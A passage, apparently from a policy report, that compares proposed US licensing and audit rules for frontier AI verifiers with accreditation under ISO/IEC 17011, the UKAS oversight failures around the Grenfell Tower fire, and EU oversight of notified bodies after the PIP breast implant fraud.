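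The July federal bill would require almost the same audit of "large" developers, meaning those that over the previous three years took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It adds that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The fines fall on developers, so a developer that hired an incompetent auditor would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, while the auditor could keep selling audits.

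| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the law? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who may do it | A third party that follows accepted auditing standards | A competent third party without a financial interest | A licensed IVO |
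| Officials who can see results | Attorney General and emergency management agency | Under Secretary and attorneys general | Under Secretary and attorneys general |
| Removal of a bad verifier | No licence to revoke | No licence to revoke | Revocation by the Under Secretary |

Very large developers would need both the compliance audit and the IVO's adequacy review. Requiring a licence only for the adequacy review makes some sense. A compliance audit is closer to ordinary auditing, and a developer's lawyers can often tell whether an auditor did it properly. An adequacy review requires much more expertise, and a customer can't easily tell whether the verifier has it.

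The unlicensed audit would also be harder to review afterwards. The July bill lets a developer restrict its auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing material. These limits protect trade secrets, but an official who doubted the audit might find few records to check. For licensed IVOs, security rules must be "narrowly tailored", and both the IVO and the developer must keep the supporting material for at least five years.

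Two other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, contains the pilot programme that TechNet complained about in California. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), another trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill in May, but he signed it. Ohio's HB 628, still a proposal when TechNet cited it last summer, would create IVOs similar to California's.

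### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's June policy framework falls between the Illinois and federal designs. Developers would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the review could have no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator could question the developer and use its most capable models. It could also publish its disagreements with the developer's risk report and any other concerns, including about how the developer treated it during the review, as long as it protected confidential information.

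That last freedom could help a licensing authority. If Oxbow publishes a mild review and another evaluator of the same company reports that staff refused to answer its questions, the authority would want to know whether Oxbow had asked the same questions.

Anthropic also suggested that governments publish standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system, support new evaluation organisations, and provide government or pooled funding. Pooled funding would address the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act's independence rules, because Oxbow would no longer depend for its income on the company it was assessing. But whoever managed the pool would decide which evaluators to pay, and could become a second licensing authority. Anthropic has an interest in these rules because it would be subject to them, yet it proposed giving evaluators wide freedom to criticise it.

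### One federal licence or several state ones

The best argument for a single federal licence is the shortage of specialists. If a few hundred people can evaluate frontier models and five states each need ten of them to judge verifiers, the states would take 50 people out of an already small field. Verifiers would also have to meet five sets of criteria, which would be easiest for the largest firms. A single federal office could also keep a record of every verifier's work with every client.

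States could share the work. California's law already requires its agency to accept reports prepared under similar rules, and states could also recognise each other's licences. But if every state had to accept every other state's licence, a weak verifier would apply for its licence in the most lenient state.

Industry groups also make a broader argument about cost. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it gives little indication of what a handful of verifier licences would cost.

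The argument for state licences is partly about speed. If Congress passed the July bill on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the rules. If the rules were on time and the first IVO got its licence on 1 January 2028, developers would have another year to hire one. Compulsory assessments would start in January 2029, after the first Illinois audits were due.

The July bill could also stop states from acting in the meantime. It would ban them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The ban has no delayed start and no end date, whereas the June draft's ban was wider but would have expired after three years. The July version would probably leave California's voluntary designation of IVOs in place, because it puts duties on verifiers rather than developers, but would probably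 block the compulsory testing that California's agency recommended in November. Trahan's office listed Illinois's SB 315 among the laws that the June draft would "federalize".

In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) names Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, among the signers. His own frontier AI bill had died in the Utah Senate after the White House objected to it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks licensed IVOs would assess. At the same debate, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the real question was whether the country has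 a harmonised approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of eliminating them.

A second argument for state licences is that a federal licensor's mistake would affect the whole country. Trahan's office says that state attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and enforce the law themselves, so the federal government wouldn't be "a single point of failure". This is true for developers, because the states could sue them, but only the Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence. An Illinois attorney general who read four of Oxbow's reports and thought them worthless could complain, but could not revoke Oxbow's licence. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, so a new administration that cared less about AI safety could loosen the rules for every verifier.

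The sponsors are changing the bill in response. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by the end of November. A federal minimum seems better than either extreme, though it would leave courts to decide which of two licences is more protective. For example, California's licence might have a stricter rule on conflicts of interest but a weaker test of technical skill than the federal one.

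The bill, H.R. 9925, will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees cleared over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for rules on frontier models, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. For now, no federal body licenses AI verifiers. If Congress doesn't act, Illinois developers will begin hiring auditors in 2028, when California may have designated its first IVOs.

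## How accreditation bodies assess certifiers and withdraw recognition

Governments already rely on private laboratories and certifiers to check products such as cladding panels, and accreditation bodies check the laboratories and certifiers. The United Kingdom has one national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and the United States has several, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). These bodies work to the international standard ISO/IEC 17011. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued the current edition jointly (ISO 2017), and ISO confirmed it unchanged in 2023.

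ISO/IEC 17011 settles several points that SB 813 leaves open, such as how often to visit a certifier and who should make the decision. California's agency could borrow from it, since SB 813 requires the agency to align with existing professional audit standards where practicable.

### From application to decision

Suppose Oxbow, the hypothetical verifier that tests models for misuse in biology, also wants to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage the AI systems they develop or use. It applies to an accreditation body because it hopes customers will trust its certificates more if that body has checked it.

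The application describes Oxbow's legal status, staff and premises. It also defines the scope of accreditation, meaning the kinds of work that Oxbow wants the accreditor to recognise. If the application succeeds, Oxbow can claim accreditation for certifying AI management systems but not for testing models. California's 2025 bill had no such limit. If the accreditor finds that Oxbow has lied or concealed information, it must reject the application.

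Oxbow also signs an enforceable agreement to open its records and premises, let the accreditor watch its audits, and promptly report significant changes, such as a new owner. Its contracts with clients must let the accreditor's assessors onto the clients' sites. This clause would matter a great deal for frontier AI, because a developer might otherwise refuse to let a second set of outsiders near an unreleased model.

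The accreditor must then review whether it has the competence and staff to assess Oxbow before it begins the assessment. If none of its staff understand AI auditing, it should discover that at this stage, before it has approved anyone.

Next, the accreditation body appoints a team leader and, where the work requires it, more assessors and technical experts. Oxbow learns their names in advance and can object to any of them, with reasons. This protects Oxbow from being assessed by a rival's employee, but it also lets Oxbow complain about an assessor known for being strict.

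The team starts by reviewing Oxbow's documents, and the accreditor can end the assessment there if the documents are poor enough. Under its *Standard Terms of Business*, UKAS encourages applicants that look unready to consider a pre-assessment, so that they don't pay for a full assessment and fail it. The team then does an office assessment, interviewing staff and reading the files of audits that Oxbow has already done.

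The team then conducts a witnessed assessment, going with Oxbow's auditors to a client and watching them work. The accreditor must choose a representative sample of Oxbow's activities, taking account of risk, and must justify any decision to omit witnessing.

Suppose the assessors see an Oxbow auditor approve a client's incident log without opening it. They report this in writing as a "nonconformity". Oxbow has to work out how far the problem extends and what caused it, then fix it by a deadline. The assessors can point out weaknesses but can't recommend specific solutions, so that they don't later have to judge their own advice.

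Someone outside the assessment team makes the decision, and the accreditor can't outsource it. According to UKAS's *Gain accreditation*, the assessment manager sends a recommendation to an independent decision-maker once the applicant has dealt with every mandatory finding. UKAS then publishes the scope of accreditation. If the decision goes against Oxbow, it can appeal to people who had no part in making it.

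### Keeping accreditation and losing it

ISO/IEC 17011 sets maximum intervals between checks, and national bodies can be stricter. ANAB's *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022) covers bodies that certify management systems, as Oxbow would.

| | ISO/IEC 17011 | UKAS | ANAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the cycle | Up to five years | Four years | Up to five years, or less if the certifier needs closer monitoring |
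| Routine checks | A sample of the scope, and normally a site visit, at least every two years | First visit after six months, then yearly | Office assessment at least yearly |
| Witnessed audits | Where appropriate | Several a year in its worked example | At least yearly |
| Full reassessment | Before the cycle ends | Every fourth year | In the last year of the cycle |

The accreditor can also make an extra visit at any time, for instance after a complaint. When it changes its requirements, it must check that each body it has already accredited meets the new ones. SB 813 lacks this rule, which California could easily copy.

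Accreditors usually watch, or "witness", only a tiny part of a certifier's work. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) is mandatory for members of what was then the global association of accreditors. It introduced five-year witnessing programmes to make practice more uniform between countries, according to UKAS's *Implementation of IAF MD 17*. But European Accreditation's *Question 45.8 ISO/IEC 17021-1* (2023) states that there is no fixed minimum number of witnessed audits for very small certifiers. The accreditor groups industries into clusters and watches at least one audit in each industry it selects, and perhaps more where the certifier has many clients.

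An accreditor that watched three audits a year by a certifier that issues 1,500 certificates would see 0.2 per cent of the certifier's work. A verifier of frontier models might have four clients, so three witnessed audits would cover most of its work. In this respect, frontier AI verification is easier to oversee than ordinary certification, though the verifier would still know it was being watched.

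ISO/IEC 17011 also lists unannounced visits and proficiency testing among the techniques an accreditor can use. In proficiency testing, several laboratories test the same item and an organiser compares their results. In an AI version, the organiser might give Oxbow and two rivals the same model with planted weaknesses and see who finds them.

If Oxbow falls short, the accreditor can suspend all or part of its accreditation, cut part of its scope, or withdraw it entirely. Cutting the scope would let the accreditor stop Oxbow from certifying frontier developers while still allowing it to certify hospitals. SB 813 mentions only suspension and termination.

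The accreditor writes its own criteria for choosing between these penalties, with one exception. ISO/IEC 17011 requires it to start the withdrawal process if there is evidence of fraud, or if the certifier has deliberately given false information or concealed something.

Withdrawal of accreditation under ISO/IEC 17011 does not cancel the certificates Oxbow has already issued, but Oxbow must stop mentioning its accreditation and tell affected clients about the loss and its consequences without undue delay. A client whose customers insist on an accredited certificate would presumably have to find another certifier. The accreditor must publish the date and scope of a suspension or withdrawal, but doesn't have to publish its reasons.

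### Who knows the subject, and who pays

Accreditors could not keep full-time specialists in everything from crash helmets to blood tests, so they combine assessors, who know how to examine an organisation, with technical experts in the relevant field. The experts don't need training as assessors, but they have to work under an assessor.

The specialists an accreditation body needs in a small field have often worked for the firms in it. ISO/IEC 17011 deals with this potential conflict of interest mainly by requiring staff and experts to declare any past, present or foreseeable relationship that might affect their impartiality.

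Certifiers pay the accreditation body to assess them. UKAS's *Accreditation costs* prices a year's surveillance of an example certifier at £24,450.50, including three witnessed assessments and a visit to an overseas office. UKAS charges £1,141 a day in this example, and the total covers fewer than 20 days of assessors' time. For the first assessment of an example laboratory, UKAS sends a lead assessor and two technical assessors for a day and a half each, and the total bill is £9,815.25. Assessors can't repeat much of a certifier's work in so few days, so the accreditor mostly judges inputs and process.

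Accreditors that depend on certifiers' fees have the same kind of conflict of interest as verifiers paid by the developers they assess. ISO/IEC 17011 forbids accreditors from letting commercial pressure affect their decisions, selling consultancy, or doing the kinds of testing and certification they accredit, but it doesn't forbid them from depending on fees. UKAS has no British competitor, so a certifier can't threaten to switch to a more lenient accreditor in Britain. But accreditation is often voluntary, so a certifier may be able to operate without it.

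ISO/IEC 17011 also bars accreditors from rejecting an applicant because they have already accredited enough bodies. A government that wanted to limit the number of AI verifiers, or cap their market shares as Hadfield and Clark suggested, would have to do so through its own licence.

### How accreditors check one another

Accreditation bodies evaluate each other. Until 2026 they did this through two global associations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories. According to NATA's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026), a letter from the Australian accreditor, the two agreed in 2019 to form a single organisation. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026.

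Evaluators from other accreditation bodies check that a member accreditation body meets ISO/IEC 17011. They also evaluate regional groups (IAF, 2026), such as the one for Asia and the Pacific described in APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. Members that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, under which a certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier should be acceptable in Australia, and vice versa. Global ACI wants regulators to cite the new arrangement in their laws, and will recognise the old IAF and ILAC marks during a transition.

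American states could use similar peer evaluation if they accepted each other's licences for AI verifiers, because it would help them find out which state was the most lenient. However, the evaluators work for bodies that will be evaluated themselves, and all these bodies benefit when countries accept each other's certificates. They have a reason to protect the arrangement's reputation, and perhaps also to avoid an embarrassing public failure.

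### What a certificate for AI management covers

Accreditors can already apply this system to AI. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. According to *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) from BSI, the British standards body, certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) notes that accreditors and peer assessors can use the standard as their criteria.

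In Oxbow's case, UKAS would follow ISO/IEC 17011, Oxbow would follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006, and Oxbow's client would follow ISO/IEC 42001. The client can be any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI systems (IEC, 2025), so a frontier developer and a bank with a chatbot could hold the same type of certificate.

The certificate means an auditor has found that the organisation manages its AI in an orderly way, for example by assigning responsibility for risks, assessing them, keeping records and correcting its mistakes. This has some value, since a developer that can't say who approves a release is unlikely to be handling dangerous capabilities well.

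Oxbow's certificate covers whether a developer followed its procedures, not how any model behaves. Suppose a frontier developer has a procedure for testing each model for biological misuse before release. Oxbow's auditors confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded the result and had the right manager sign it. If the test used weak attacks, the model could still help someone grow a pathogen, even though Oxbow was right to issue the certificate. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the certificate is closer to a compliance review than to an adequacy review. It also gives no specific assurance about a model the developer finishes a month after the audit.

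Accreditation adds even less information about the model. ISO/IEC 17011 prohibits certifiers from implying that the accreditor has approved a client's product or management system, because the accreditor has assessed only the certifier.

There seems to be no reliable public count of certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditors must publish the scope of each body they accredit, so someone could compile a count from their separate lists.

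### What UKAS missed before the Grenfell Tower fire

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, had issued a certificate for the cladding panels. The Building Research Establishment, a government agency until it was privatised in 1997, had run large-scale fire tests on walls containing two brands of insulation used on the tower. UKAS had accredited both organisations. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, has a chapter on UKAS.

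UKAS often didn't follow its own timetable. Its policy was to review each of the BBA's 13 product categories at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it reviewed the walls and cladding category only once, in 2009. It was also supposed to watch BRE carry out a live large-scale fire test every four years. UKAS planned to watch one every year from 2011 to 2016, but watched only one, in 2016.

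When UKAS did assess the BBA, it tended to check general paperwork. Assessors looked at whether the BBA had followed the steps in its contracts with manufacturers. The contract for the Grenfell panels listed matters such as "behaviour under fire" but didn't specify what the BBA's project manager should do about them, so the assessors couldn't tell whether the manager had done the work properly, or at all. UKAS had a committee of outside advisers on construction, but the committee rarely discussed fire safety, and never after 2000.

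UKAS found some problems at BRE but didn't establish their cause. In 2012 it found that BRE was barely auditing its own work and threatened not to renew its accreditation. BRE satisfied UKAS at the next visit and improved somewhat in 2013, but UKAS recorded problems with the audits again in 2014 and 2015. The Inquiry thought UKAS should have made BRE find the underlying cause.

The 2012 threat seems to have worked for about a year. UKAS may have found it hard to go further, because for many years BRE was the only organisation in the country that could run these large-scale tests, and suspending it would have stopped the tests. The Inquiry doesn't say that this influenced UKAS, but an authority with only one or two AI verifiers would have the same difficulty.

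UKAS also relied on certifiers to report their own mistakes. In 2014 the BBA learned that its certificate for one of the insulation products contained a very serious misstatement about fire. It did not tell UKAS or record the error where UKAS might have found it. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that IVOs report their own mistaken findings would also depend on their honesty.

UKAS could have relied less on trust by making more unannounced assessments. Its *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* provides for them, but the Inquiry found that UKAS rarely carried them out.

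### What UKAS missed after the fire

The evidence from 2017 is the most worrying, because by then UKAS knew what to investigate. It visited the BBA in July and August to examine the certificate for the Grenfell panels. It had also received a complaint that the BBA lacked competence and paid too little attention to fire.

In July the UKAS assessors demanded only two corrections to the certificate, both for errors the BBA had already found. They reported that suitable test data supported the certificate's claims. They missed that the manufacturer's fire performance certificates covered only panels fixed with rivets, although builders could also fold the panels into "cassettes". The file also showed that the manufacturer had negotiated the wording of the certificate with the BBA, and UKAS did not question this.

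The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012. UKAS allowed the appointment because its policy required a gap of only two years. He had played no part in certifying the Grenfell panels, and his assistants had no connection to the BBA. But the Inquiry called the appointment unwise because he was reviewing a period that included his own time there. It judged the assessment too lenient and said UKAS should have considered suspending the BBA's accreditation.

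More frequent visits would probably not have been enough. If assessors missed these errors in 2017, weeks after the fire and with the file in front of them, a routine visit in 2013 might well have missed them too.

In October 2020, the insulation maker Kingspan told BRE that it was withdrawing several fire test reports because the material tested did not represent the product it was selling. The trade press soon reported this, but UKAS noticed only in March 2021. It sent John Leadbeater, its fire testing specialist, to carry out a special assessment. He found no evidence that BRE had run the tests incorrectly, but he found weaknesses in its documents and internal audits. He advised that there might be grounds for suspension if the next visit found the same problems.

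BRE objected to Leadbeater's report. UKAS replaced it with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew that version too and left the criticisms for the next routine assessment. Leadbeater carried out that assessment in the summer of 2021 and made numerous adverse findings. But the assessment covered BRE's current performance, so his earlier observations about its history were no longer discussed. The Inquiry warned that this approach lets a certifier present each failure as isolated.

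An AI verifier could do the same thing more easily, because its methods change quickly. If Oxbow replaced its tests every six months, it could answer any criticism by saying it no longer used the tests in question. A licensing authority would need to keep its old findings and look for patterns in them. ISO/IEC 17011 helps a little by requiring accreditors to keep records for the current accreditation cycle and the previous one.

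### The reply from UKAS, and the reforms

Lorraine Turner, UKAS's accreditation director, accepted much of the criticism. She testified that it "appears to be the case" that the 2021 findings showed BRE had not learned from the past, The Independent reported. She also agreed that UKAS had paid too little attention to the BBA's certification work. In its closing statement to the Inquiry, UKAS accepted that its systems needed improvement and said it had changed its policies and procedures.

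UKAS also changed its standard terms to make clear that accredited bodies must tell it about developments like the BBA's mistake of 2014, and that confidentiality doesn't stop UKAS from speaking out about fraud or risks to people's health and safety. When the final report came out, UKAS said that it had applied the lessons of Grenfell to its assessments and other processes and would continue that work in light of the report.

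UKAS can suspend or withdraw accreditation but has no legal powers of enforcement, and a certifier that dislikes its findings can go without accreditation if the market allows. The Inquiry found this problem the most unsatisfactory, and better policies can't solve it. SB 813's voluntary designation has the same weakness.

The British government plans to require bodies that test and certify construction products to hold a licence from the construction products regulator, according to *UK Government responds to Grenfell Tower Inquiry with key reforms* (2025) by BMTA, a trade association for testing companies. A certifier could then no longer avoid oversight by giving up its accreditation.

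The Grenfell Inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator should also take over testing and certifying products. Ministers refused, as The Construction Index's *Rayner rejects Grenfell Inquiry's certification recommendation* reported, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Government response to Grenfell Phase 2 report* (2025) confirms that the new regulator won't do that work itself. The refusal seems defensible, since a regulator that issued the certificates would have to supervise its own work. But manufacturers will still pay private certifiers, so the commercial pressure that the Inquiry blamed for the BBA's failings will remain.

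The government still relies on UKAS. It intends to require fire risk assessors to hold certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies, according to the Fire Industry Association's *Government publishes latest Grenfell Inquiry implementation report*. The government has given itself until 2028 to develop detailed proposals for the wider reforms and expects to carry them out from then on, at least 11 years after the Grenfell fire.

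## European notified bodies after the PIP breast implant scandal

Some European certifiers already need the kind of licence that Britain plans for construction products. A manufacturer can't sell a risky medical device in the European Union until a private certifier, called a notified body, has approved it. A member state authorises the certifier and notifies the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the other member states, hence the name. The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body from any member state, and the approval holds throughout the EU.

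Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, picked TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. From about 2001, PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical silicone. It sold hundreds of thousands of them worldwide before French regulators found out in 2010, and PIP collapsed that year. A French court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

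### Eight announced visits

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

TÜV was legally required to do more than visit the manufacturer. In September 2003, the EU moved breast implants into Class III, its highest-risk category of medical device, and makers had until March 2004 to have implants already on sale reassessed. The notified body had to examine a dossier describing the implant's design and audit the factory's quality system, using a team with at least one member who had assessed the technology before. It then had to inspect periodically to check that the manufacturer was following the approved system. If the manufacturer no longer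 met the requirements and didn't correct the problem, the notified body had to suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate.

The law also let a notified body demand any information it needed, make unannounced visits and test products. But the law used the word "may" for unannounced visits, so TÜV could choose never to make one.

PIP's dossier could have described a good implant while the factory made a different one. An AI verifier faces the same danger if a developer shows it one version of a model and releases another, because the verifier can't tell from documents alone, however well kept, which version customers get.

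### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000 and asked the court to hold it liable for any future losses. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when TÜV had no reason to suspect PIP. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what European law required of a notified body.

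The EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to act "with all due diligence", and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take every step necessary to meet their obligations. The court rejected some parties' argument that notified bodies should have broad discretion over these measures, reasoning that a notified body couldn't do its job if it were free to ignore warning signs.

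This standard has a weakness. Invoices and product tests could have produced the evidence against PIP, but TÜV had to examine them only if it already had evidence from another source. A verifier that doesn't make such checks is unlikely to find the evidence that would require them.

On liability, the court held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, disagreeing with the German appeal court. But it left national law to decide when patients can sue them, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. EU law requires only that countries not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

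National courts have disagreed about whether TÜV was liable to patients. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, though it accepted in a later case that patients could in principle sue a notified body for breaching its duties.

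The French litigation continued for more than a decade after PIP collapsed. Lawsuits may compensate some patients, but they are far too slow to warn a licensing authority about a bad verifier. They do give verifiers a reason to be careful, and the immunity in the American FRONTIER Act would largely remove that reason.

### Joint assessments and surprise inspections

The Commission began changing the system before any of these cases ended. Part of the problem was that each country supervised its own notified bodies, but patients everywhere in the EU relied on their certificates. A lenient authority in one country could therefore let a weak certifier into every national market.

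From 2013, joint teams of experts from the Commission and other member states examined notified bodies alongside the national authority. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), made both practices compulsory. It took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic.

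If Oxbow, the hypothetical AI verifier, wanted to certify medical software, it would apply to its national authority, which would check the application and write a preliminary report. The Commission would normally appoint three experts, one of its own and two from other member states. They would study the file and then join the national officials on a visit to Oxbow, which would have to correct any failings. A committee of national authorities would recommend whether to designate Oxbow, but its own national authority would decide. The other member states and the Commission would then have 28 days to object.

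The regulation generally requires people who review technical files to have a relevant degree and four years of professional experience, including two years of designing, making, testing or using the technology. A body's designation lists the types of device it may assess, so approval for software wouldn't let Oxbow certify implants.

After designation, the national authority must assess each notified body at least once a year. It must also watch the body's auditors work at a manufacturer's facility and review a sample of their past assessments. The MDR originally required a full reassessment, again with a joint team, three years after designation and every fourth year after that. The Commission later changed the interval to five years, about the length of an accreditation cycle.

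Notified bodies must also monitor manufacturers more closely, auditing each one at least once a year. A lead auditor generally can't work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. At least once every five years, the notified body must visit unannounced and test a sample of the devices. PIP's fraud lasted about nine years, so this rule would have required at least one unannounced visit.

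For Class III devices, the notified body must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantity of those materials a manufacturer bought or made matches the number of finished devices. If an implant maker bought enough approved silicone for 10,000 implants but sold 100,000, an auditor could see that something was wrong without chemical testing.

A similar check might work for AI. If a developer claimed to have run 50,000 safety tests on the final version of a model, its computing logs should show roughly the right amount of use, on the right dates and with the right version. The developer could fake the logs, but it would have to fake them consistently, which is harder than writing a false report.

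### The shortage

About 80 notified bodies could certify medical devices in the EU around the time of the PIP scandal. Some gave up or narrowed their work after the first joint assessments, and the MDR then required all the others to apply again. Applications opened in November 2017, and the first body received its new designation 14 months later, in January 2019. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies, including TÜV Rheinland, had received new designations.

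By October 2026 there were 51 notified bodies, according to *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to them. It cites a Commission survey in which 71 per cent of notified bodies reported that an MDR product certificate takes more than 13 months. It also estimates that more than 15,000 applications are waiting, which would be about 290 for each body. The company has an interest in overstating the backlog, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the survey figure alone suggests a serious shortage of capacity.

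The fall in the number of notified bodies was only part of the reason for the queue. The MDR also increased demand by requiring manufacturers to get new certificates, under tougher rules, for devices already on sale, at the same time as the notified bodies themselves had to requalify.

The EU responded by extending old certificates. In 2023 it moved the deadline for replacing them from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Patients have therefore spent years relying on approvals from the system that failed to catch PIP, presumably including some from certifiers that never qualified under the new system. The strict entry rules protected patients only from certificates that new applicants would have issued, while the shortage of certifiers kept many older certificates in use.

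The loss of about 30 bodies doesn't show that the entry test was too strict. The system is better off if those bodies were careless, but patients were worse off if they were small, competent bodies that couldn't afford the process. A queue would form in either case, so its length can't show which happened. An authority would need to know why each body left, for example whether it withdrew its application before the joint team arrived or after the team found serious failings.

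Politicians will also hear more about overly strict oversight than about lax oversight, because manufacturers complain about delays immediately, whereas PIP's fraud took about nine years to come to light. A strict authority is therefore mostly under pressure to become more lenient.

Frontier AI verifiers would have fewer clients than medical device verifiers, but also far fewer specialists to draw on. If a state made verification compulsory on the same day that verifiers first needed a licence, it would repeat the MDR's bad timing. It could avoid this by licensing several verifiers first and only then setting a deadline for developers.

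The EU is now trying to speed up certification. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and reduce the burden on companies. A separate Commission regulation, adopted in 2026, sets maximum times for assessments from 25 February 2027 and limits how often a notified body can stop the clock to question the manufacturer. From 2028, each notified body must also publish its median time from application to certificate.

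Manufacturers will be able to compare notified bodies on speed, but they won't have an equally simple figure for thoroughness. A body that asks difficult questions will look slower than one that doesn't. Deadlines might cut wasted time without lowering standards, since much of the delay apparently comes from incomplete files going back and forth. But national authorities would have to review more of the fastest bodies' files to be sure that standards hadn't fallen.

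### When a notified body loses its designation

Under the MDR, the national authority that designated a notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw its designation if the body no longer meets the requirements, is failing in its obligations or hasn't made the corrections it was told to make. The authority chooses the penalty based on how serious the failure is. A suspension can last up to a year, and the authority can renew it once for the same period.

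The notified body has 10 days to tell its manufacturers about the change. The authority must make sure that somebody keeps the body's files and gives other countries' authorities access to them on request. Within three months of announcing the change, the authority must report to the Commission and the other member states on how the change affects the body's certificates.

The authority then has to separate good certificates from bad ones. It must require the notified body to suspend or withdraw any that it "unduly issued", within a reasonable time that the authority sets. The other certificates can remain valid on certain conditions:

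| What happens to the notified body | How long its other certificates can last | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or restriction | As long as the suspension or restriction | Within a month, the authority confirms that there is no safety issue and sets out a plan to fix the problem. Alternatively, it confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates in the meantime. If the body can't look after its existing certificates, the manufacturer has three months to show that another body is doing so |
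| Withdrawal of designation | Nine months, which the manufacturer's national authority can extend by three months at a time, up to 12 extra months | The manufacturer's national authority confirms that there is no safety issue, and another body takes immediate responsibility and will finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal |
| Voluntary closure | Nine months | Another body accepts responsibility in writing and completes a full assessment within that time |

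A notified body that plans to close must also give a year's notice.

Suppose Oxbow lost its designation on 1 March 2028. Its sound certificates could remain valid until 1 December 2028, but the body taking over would have until 1 March 2029 to finish its assessments. If it used all that time, the certificates would expire three months before the assessments were finished unless the manufacturer's national authority extended them.

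These rules settle a question that California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act leave open. They also avoid treating all the certificates alike, since a verifier may do careless work for only some of its clients.

When a notified body is removed, each manufacturer it certified has to persuade another body with spare capacity to take immediate responsibility for devices it has never examined. Most notified bodies have waiting times of more than a year, so a manufacturer might struggle to find a willing replacement. If it couldn't, its certificate would lapse even if the device was safe.

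The authority also needs to work out which certificates the body should never have issued, by reopening every client's files and perhaps repeating tests. A small team might manage this in a few months for a removed verifier of frontier models with four clients, but the authority will probably have to check only a sample for a notified body with thousands of certificates.

### The AI Act's version

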